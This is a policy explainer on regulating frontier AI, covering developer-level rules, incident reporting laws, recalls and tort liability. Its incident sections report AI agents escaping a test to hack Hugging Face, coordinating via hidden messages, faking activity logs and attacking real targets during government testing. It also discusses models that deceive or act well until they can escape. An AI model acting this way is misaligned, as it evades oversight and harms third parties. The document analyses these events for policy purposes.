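This is a worst-case reading of a bill that never became law, and they allowed that judges might have rejected it. A short list of uses and a narrower definition of "decision" would remove much of the burden. These changes would not address the other half of Ball's argument, that such rules miss the risks peculiar to frontier models. He imagined AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, while the developer, which might have prevented most of them, would have little or no duty to do so. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can't be expected to detect that, and they may be the people it deceives.

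### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan also found the model a poor trigger for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, after an amendment, more than $100 million of computing. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem before answering and did better when it had more computing power for that step. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

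Even adding up computing power is hard. If one model writes the training data for another, a regulator has to decide whether the first model's work counts towards the second's total, and whether to count runs that fail and restart. States could settle these questions differently, and a developer would have reason to choose the accounting that kept it under the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned of the opposite problem, that a broad definition would burden fairly harmless models. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities avoids the accounting but gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

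Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies according to their spending on AI research. In their sample law, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. "Covered" means work on models intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a bank's in-house fraud detector would not count. They offered the $1 billion figure as an illustration. A spending test would include a company that spends billions on research but has little revenue, whereas the heaviest duties in California's 2025 law could miss it because they depend partly on revenue.

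They compared AI developers to banks. A pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so drug law can focus on the product. But a bank's services can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators watch the bank itself. An AI developer can likewise lose a valuable algorithm to a foreign spy, or let an employee sabotage its safety systems, without any change in a model's properties. It may also have two models that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as a capable agent and a weaker model that knows about pathogens.

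Regulating companies also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as "new". A covered developer could report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or using, and report big decisions in between. This is one of the milder options that Ball and Ramakrishnan considered, though they took no position on how strict the rules should be. Stricter options include compulsory outside audits and a chief risk officer who answers to the board. The strictest is to treat AI companies like nuclear power stations, with operating licences and constant inspection. Congress has considered milder rules. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies.

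If a company split itself up to stay under the $1 billion trigger, regulators could easily spot it because there are so few developers at the frontier, and courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one. Falling costs are a more serious problem. Ball estimated that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $10 million in two years, and companies far below the trigger could build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they had no very good answer to this. They suggested investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and thought the largest developers would still need rules of their own because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

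### Harm before there is a product

Exempting research from regulation requires a line between research and use. Ng drew it at the point where engineers build a model into software for a particular purpose. On that definition, a system being tested in a company's data centre, with no end-users, does not yet count as a use. But internal deployment can mean having a model write code, check the company's security or, in one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, trade on financial markets. A law could count that as a use, but it would be difficult to enforce without some duty to report, since people outside the company may not know that the model exists.

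Testing complicates the case for exempting research from rules, because testing is research. During an internal evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did what people had asked, and the sandboxes (isolated systems meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, a rule about research, requiring decent sandboxes, would have prevented the break-in. He could reply that OpenAI's managers, whom Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held responsible, should answer for the damage under ordinary law. That works for damage a company can repair or pay for.

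Government testers had a similar failure the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in a hacking test acted against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the institute's technical paper on his blog, reported 19 instances across 122 attempts at the test. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. It stopped the tests, cut off access to the models and briefed the national cyber security authorities.

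The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, which fits LeCun's explanation. But bad instructions can't fully explain the attacks. In a follow-up published in October, the institute found that a model did not attack less often when told its target was a real, unrelated person.

An exemption for research would have covered both tests. A rule triggered by $1 billion in spending would have applied to OpenAI but not to the institute, which doesn't build frontier models. A rule on containing dangerous tests would therefore have to apply to whoever runs them, including governments, as registration rules for germ laboratories do. It would also have to be light enough for outside testers to keep working, since licensing and most of its alternatives depend on them.

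Using AI to build the next AI is another kind of internal deployment, and it can cause harm even if no model escapes. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that a model with aims its developer never intended could spread that flaw by helping to create new models or monitor the company's own security. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the framework would give federal officials a closer look at the practice while Clayton's task force works out the government's relationship with developers. Disclosure could alert officials to a case that Ball and Ramakrishnan described, in which a regulated model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a successor with too little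 computing power to cross the legal threshold.

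## How do product rules work once an AI system is on the market?

Most products go on sale without a permit, and governments deal with the dangerous ones afterwards. Post-market rules for AI follow the same cycle as those for cars and drugs. The maker monitors its product in use and reports serious incidents to an authority. The maker, the authority or both then investigate. If they find a fault, the maker repairs or withdraws the product, voluntarily or under an order. A company that breaks the rules pays a fine.

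The cycle can catch faults that tests before release would almost certainly miss. Suppose a driverless taxi does something dangerous on one ride in a million (an invented rate). A trial of 10,000 rides has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. A fleet that gives half a million rides a week, as Waymo's did in November 2026, will run into it about once every two weeks, but with real passengers on board.

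### Europe's duties and deadlines

Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, lets the provider gather the data from the businesses that use the system or from other sources, but police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says the aim is for providers to learn from experience and correct faults in time, including faults in systems that go on learning after sale.

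The provider must then report any serious incident to the national authority. The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts infrastructure or amounts to a "widespread infringement" of consumers' rights. It can send an incomplete report first. The law firm Freshfields notes that if a business using the system can't reach the provider within 24 hours, the business takes over the provider's duties.

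If a hiring tool marks down older applicants, that could count as a breach of fundamental rights, which the provider would have to report within 15 days. But the employer sees only a ranked list and each applicant only a rejection, so the 15 days may never start unless the provider compares scores by age.

After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which for a serious risk can include ordering the system off the market. The Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. For software, a recall usually means disabling it.

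Hardly any of this has a practical effect yet. *Article 73*, an annotated online copy of the text, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that July's postponement covered only Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they were not postponed. But Chapter III contains the rules on which systems are high-risk, and those rules don't start until December 2027, so the reporting duty probably has few systems to apply to before then. The Commission's guidance on incidents is also late. It was due in August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft.

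Frontier models have had a reporting duty since August 2025. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, sets deadlines for companies that sign it:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

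The company updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report has to analyse the root cause, including what the model produced, what inputs led to it and which safeguards failed. It also covers any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission's AI Office could enforce the underlying rules on new models from August 2026 and on older ones a year later.

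### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

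- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
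- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The reporting form requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use, which is much less than the European code requires. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. That duty covers models that no customer has seen, which a rule limited to products on sale would not cover.

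The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. The Act doesn't let anyone order a developer to fix or withdraw a model, but it does make a large developer's own published safety framework enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

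New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. For incident reports, the main difference between the two laws is the deadline, which Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules, so New York could ask for more detail without a new statute. The original bill had fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. The governor announced much lower maximums when she signed it.

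| | EU, high-risk uses | EU, frontier models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | National authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the main provider duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
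| In effect | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European maximum is the higher of the two figures, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. A single $1 million fine under California's law would be only 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so the law relies much more on embarrassment than on fines.

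### The break-in that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53 had its first real test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident under California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require serious harm, and there had been none. The fourth category is deception. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The exemption for tests arguably didn't apply,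 because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to meet was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the damage was limited and any link to a future disaster was remote.

Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services agreed at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published an investigation. They reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left secret messages for one another, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

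The faked logs make the case for "deceptive techniques" much stronger than it looked in July, but they don't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The reporting rule is also circular, because a developer has to know whether an incident involved deception before it must report it. Here, outside investigators published the evidence about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The European code avoids this problem by listing serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring injury, and it gives signatories five days to report them. But the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

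Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. They would let a developer send a brief notice first and the details once it has contained the problem. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to catch every security breach at an AI company. Many trivial reports would waste time, but a form with four questions takes little effort to fill in, and an agent swarm breaking into another company is a serious incident.

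In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 November, the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress when he said this, and his claim can't be tested because the governor vetoed SB 1047.

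Requiring developers to report incidents doesn't ensure a full investigation. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood investigate, and it set the terms. The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services review what developers send but gives it no power to demand more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has that power under other laws. He opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

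### Waymo and the meaning of a software recall

Driverless cars make their mistakes on public roads, where officials can see them. In 2026 several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. State officers were therefore present for at least one of the errors, and California did not have to rely on Waymo to learn of it. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's November article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

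California was able to act before a crash because companies need state permits to run driverless cars there, and officials can narrow those permits without first winning a lawsuit. SB 53 would not usually let the state act against a chatbot before it caused harm. The quickest post-market action of the year therefore depended on a licence. Waymo itself decided to pause in other states.

By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops, a car news site, reported that one of them had no fix yet. In American law, a vehicle recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard. Once the maker concludes that a vehicle has such a problem, it has five working days to tell the federal regulator, and it must provide a free remedy. The remedy is often new software that doesn't require a trip to a garage, and a company that runs its own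 fleet can install it without waiting for owners to respond. Until engineers have written the software, the company has to keep the car out of situations where the fault is dangerous.

A restriction to city streets did less damage than a complete ban would have. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo has an obvious interest in that figure, but if it is roughly right, taking all its cars off the road over a fault at construction sites would have moved passengers into more dangerous cars.

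Developers can recall a model in much the same way while it runs on their own servers. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after finding that it flattered users too much, as the company told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could restore an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had rehearsed doing so. A rollback works only if an earlier version was safe. Otherwise, the developer has to restrict the model or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable.

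### Consumer-protection law

American officials can also use existing consumer-protection law to act after an AI system is released. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

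The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC had not announced any finding against either company. If the FTC finds a violation, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order requiring the company to make specific changes, and can seek fines if the company disobeys.

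States can go to court themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, summarises their unproven allegations that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Private plaintiffs have also sued over alleged injuries, but an attorney general can seek changes to the product on the public's behalf without waiting for a victim to sue.

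California filed its own suit on Monday 16 November, as Holtzclaw (2026) reported in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*. Bonta alleges that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state's own emergency office had said OpenAI didn't need to report the incident. Existing law can therefore fill some of the gaps in SB 53, but slowly, since the state took nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure just to file the suit.

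### Incidents nobody counts

There is still no public count of the incidents that developers have reported under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first summary by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's tracking page for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows nothing filed yet. The office will anonymise and combine the incidents, so readers may not learn which company had which problem. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. Secrecy can make companies more candid with officials, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a low count came from safe models, poor detection or a high reporting threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that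 it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It also says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Much of what the public now knows about them comes from company announcements and reporters. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins similar to OpenAI's soon after OpenAI disclosed its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

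Employees could reveal incidents that their managers keep quiet, but SB 53's special protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

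Better logs would help investigators reconstruct what happened. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will require providers and business users of those systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A logging rule must also require the records to be stored where the model can't alter them, as the case of the OpenAI agents that faked their activity logs shows.

### Harm before the fix, and models nobody can recall

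Post-market rules usually help only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. A developer can limit the number of people exposed by releasing a model in stages. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations, a preview with a million conversations will probably produce about ten cases, and the developer can fix the fault before the model reaches a hundred million people. OpenAI's 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 worked roughly like this, though at the government's request. Staged release protects much less against a single catastrophic misuse, because one preview customer may be enough to cause it, and it does nothing to prevent harm during internal testing.

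Open-weight models interrupt the cycle of monitoring and correction at two points. First, the developer can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers. Hochul's signing memorandum for the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows for this by letting a developer describe the limits of its knowledge in an incident report when an unaffiliated outsider has modified the model. Second, when investigators find a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a criminal who finds the fault useful won't.

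Lawmakers could require sites that host models to take down a dangerous one, warn everyone who had downloaded it and block new uploads of the same file. They could also require cloud companies to stop running the model for customers once an authority had ordered its withdrawal. These duties would reach businesses and casual users, who mostly get their models from a few large sites and rent computers to run them. But small changes to the file would defeat simple matching, and copies on private machines would survive. The last dependable chance to stop an open-weight model whose misuse could be catastrophic is before the developer publishes its parameters.

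## Can lawsuits make developers pay for the risks they create?

Someone injured by an AI system can already sue the developer, without waiting for a regulator, under tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let injured people seek compensation from whoever wronged them. The Trump administration prefers tort law to new rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The idea is that a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them.

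### Negligence, strict liability and defects

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused an injury the law compensates. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives three examples of cases a developer might lose. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment. In the second, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how criminals could misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he couldn't have built alone. The first example was published two years before OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face.

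Most of the argument in a negligence case is about what reasonable care would have been. Courts consider safety statutes, expert evidence and industry custom. If the defendant skipped a test that every leading developer runs, that is strong evidence of negligence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this inquiry is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, he wrote in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy vehicle. He expects courts to ask whether AI companies used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built a system they understood so poorly.

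If a criminal misused the model, the developer can argue that it couldn't have foreseen the crime. Companies that have publicly warned about this kind of misuse would have a hard time arguing that. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun makers from suits over entirely foreseeable shootings, and that states could differ over AI in the same way.

American courts apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to add frontier AI development, but courts rarely add activities to the list, and they usually don't apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially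 useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

Product liability mixes the two. The claimant has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. The defect can be a fault in one unit, a missing warning or a bad design. In many states, proving a bad design means describing a safer one that the company could practicably have used, which is close to proving negligence. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm, the safer design might end the conversation and direct the user to help. It is much harder to say which change to a model with billions of parameters would have prevented an agent from hacking a bank. The claimant may also have to persuade the court that software is a product at all. As of 2024, most courts that had considered the question had said it wasn't, unless it came inside a physical object.

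### How expected damages change a developer's precautions

Let x be what a developer spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and H the harm an accident would do. Society is best off when the developer picks the x that makes

x + p(x) × H

as small as possible. A developer that always has to pay for the harm faces exactly this sum, so its cheapest choice is also the best one for everyone else. The table applies this to a release that could cause a $1 billion accident. All the figures are invented.

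| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
| Standard tests | $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $15 million |
| Standard tests and a month's work on safeguards | $12 million | 0.2% | $2 million | $14 million |
| Standard tests and three months' work on safeguards | $25 million | 0.1% | $1 million | $26 million |

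Without liability, the developer pays only for precautions, so it takes none. Under strict liability, it runs the tests and does a month of extra work, because that option has the lowest total cost, $14 million.

Under negligence, the result depends on how the court decides whether the developer was careful enough. In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The month of extra work costs $7 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent, and the threat of damages would lead it to do the work. But if courts only ask whether the developer ran the standard tests, as Weil expects, the developer will spend $5 million on those tests, skip the extra work and owe nothing.

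The table leaves out the benefits of releasing the model, which matter to the choice between strict liability and negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale law professor who examined company-based rules with Dean Ball, defends negligence partly by arguing that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Without those benefits, strict liability looks clearly better.

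Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million and benefit the rest of society by $500 million, but would cause $150 million of expected harm even after every sensible precaution. Releasing it would bring society a net gain of $450 million. A strictly liable developer would lose $50 million and so would not release it, while a careful developer under a negligence rule would. Weil replies that customers would pay higher prices for a model whose benefits exceed its risks. This works for benefits the customers receive themselves, but less well for benefits to others, such as when a researcher uses the model to find a security flaw and everyone who uses the repaired software is safer.

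### Pricing a catastrophe through a smaller accident

The same table shows what happens when a developer can't pay the full damages. A developer with $100 million in total assets can lose no more than that, so its expected damages without any precautions fall from $30 million to $3 million. That is less than the standard tests cost, so it takes no precautions. A company in this position is called judgment-proof. Every company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

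In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes over enforcing rules before any harm occurred. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objected that this can't work for the worst catastrophes, since no one could collect the damages. He proposed making developers pay for those risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the claimant's loss, but they can add punitive damages to punish and deter. Weil would use punitive damages to charge the developer for a catastrophe that could have happened but didn't.

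His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the case also shows that the system will deceive people to complete its task, and a system more aware of its situation might have behaved well until it had the chance to do something far worse. The Hugging Face break-in looks like a similar case, because the damage was limited but the agents' behaviour was alarming.

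Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected losses are

- accident: 1/100 × $100 million = $1 million
- catastrophe: 1/100,000 × $10 trillion = $100 million.

Ordinary damages make the developer take account of the first figure and almost none of the second, because no company could pay $10 trillion. To make it take account of both, a court has to collect an expected $100 million through an accident that happens only 1% of the time. The punitive award D must therefore satisfy

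1/100 × D = $100 million, so D = $10 billion.

The developer would pay $10.1 billion, including compensation, after the smaller accident. Before release, its expected bill would be $101 million, equal to the total expected loss.

This calculation assumes that the same precautions reduce both risks. If better containment halves both, the developer's expected bill and the expected harm both fall by $50.5 million. But if a filter halves only the chance of the accident, and the punitive award is fixed at $10 billion, the developer still saves $50.5 million while the public gains only $500,000. The developer would spend far too much on the filter, which would also remove half of the warnings. A precaution that made only the catastrophe less likely would save the developer nothing.

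A court could correct for this by recalculating the award. With the filter, the accident has a 0.5% chance, so the award would rise to $20 billion to keep the expected charge for the catastrophe at $100 million. But the court would need good estimates of both probabilities, and nobody has a reliable way to measure a 1-in-100,000 chance of something that has never happened. Weil accepts that researchers would have to develop methods for this.

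The proposal also works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes. In the example they are 1,000 times as likely. If they were only ten times as likely, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil says governments may need approval regulation as a backstop if these accidents turn out to be rare. The more cautious system he describes, which behaves well until it can break free, would give no warning.

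American courts would probably resist such awards. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. A 1993 case supports Weil's position. The court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and a developer that took every known precaution would have a much better case for a smaller award.

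### Insolvency, proof and delay

Punitive damages do little to deter a start-up, which couldn't pay $10 billion, let alone $10 trillion. A rich company could also limit what it would have to pay by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. If insurance were compulsory, an insurer would cover damages up to the policy's limit. The economist Steven Shavell gave companies' inability to pay as one reason to regulate some risks in advance. Even when a defendant can pay, judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability because they consider it unfair, van der Merwe and colleagues note.

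Proving causation is difficult under every rule, including strict liability. If a criminal steals someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A victim who does find out must still show which of several companies' actions caused the loss. Losses can also be too small to justify a lawsuit. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, who lost only a place in one class. If a developer's agents did this a million times, the total harm would be substantial, but perhaps nobody would sue.

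One partial remedy is to infer fault from what an AI system did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. Ramakrishnan would extend this approach to negligence cases against AI developers. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness.

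Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped design, is tougher on developers. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's mental state, so the bill lets a court presume the one it would infer if a human had acted the same way, unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

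A tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and by then the model may be obsolete. Most viable claims settle, and settlements create no precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the prospect of long, expensive litigation can make developers more careful well before any judgment.

They also describe a less obvious weakness, which is that liability deters a developer according to the developer's own estimate of the risk. If ten companies have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger will be the keenest to release, and the threat of damages will deter it the least. A rule that requires every developer to run the same tests doesn't depend on a company's opinion of its own model.

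### Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, but he calls relying on after-the-fact liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He worries that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

The threat of lawsuits could discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. If a developer tests whether its model can attack power grids, finds that it can, and releases it anyway, the test report may become the claimant's best evidence. If the developer never runs the test, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable developer would have, which is difficult when the field has few settled practices. Developers also have a reason to avoid discussing their concerns by email. Regulators and outside researchers learn about new dangers largely from developers, so less testing and documentation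 could also weaken licensing and the other alternatives to it.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan and his co-authors suggested several ways to reduce the problem. A law could require developers to investigate and record risks, or require courts to treat an investigation as evidence of care. It could also replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. A developer would then have to pay whether or not it knew about a danger, so it would benefit from finding the danger and fixing it. But internal documents would still help a claimant prove what caused the harm. They would matter even more under Weil's proposal. A court setting punitive damages would naturally start with the developer's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which gives the developer a reason not to make one.

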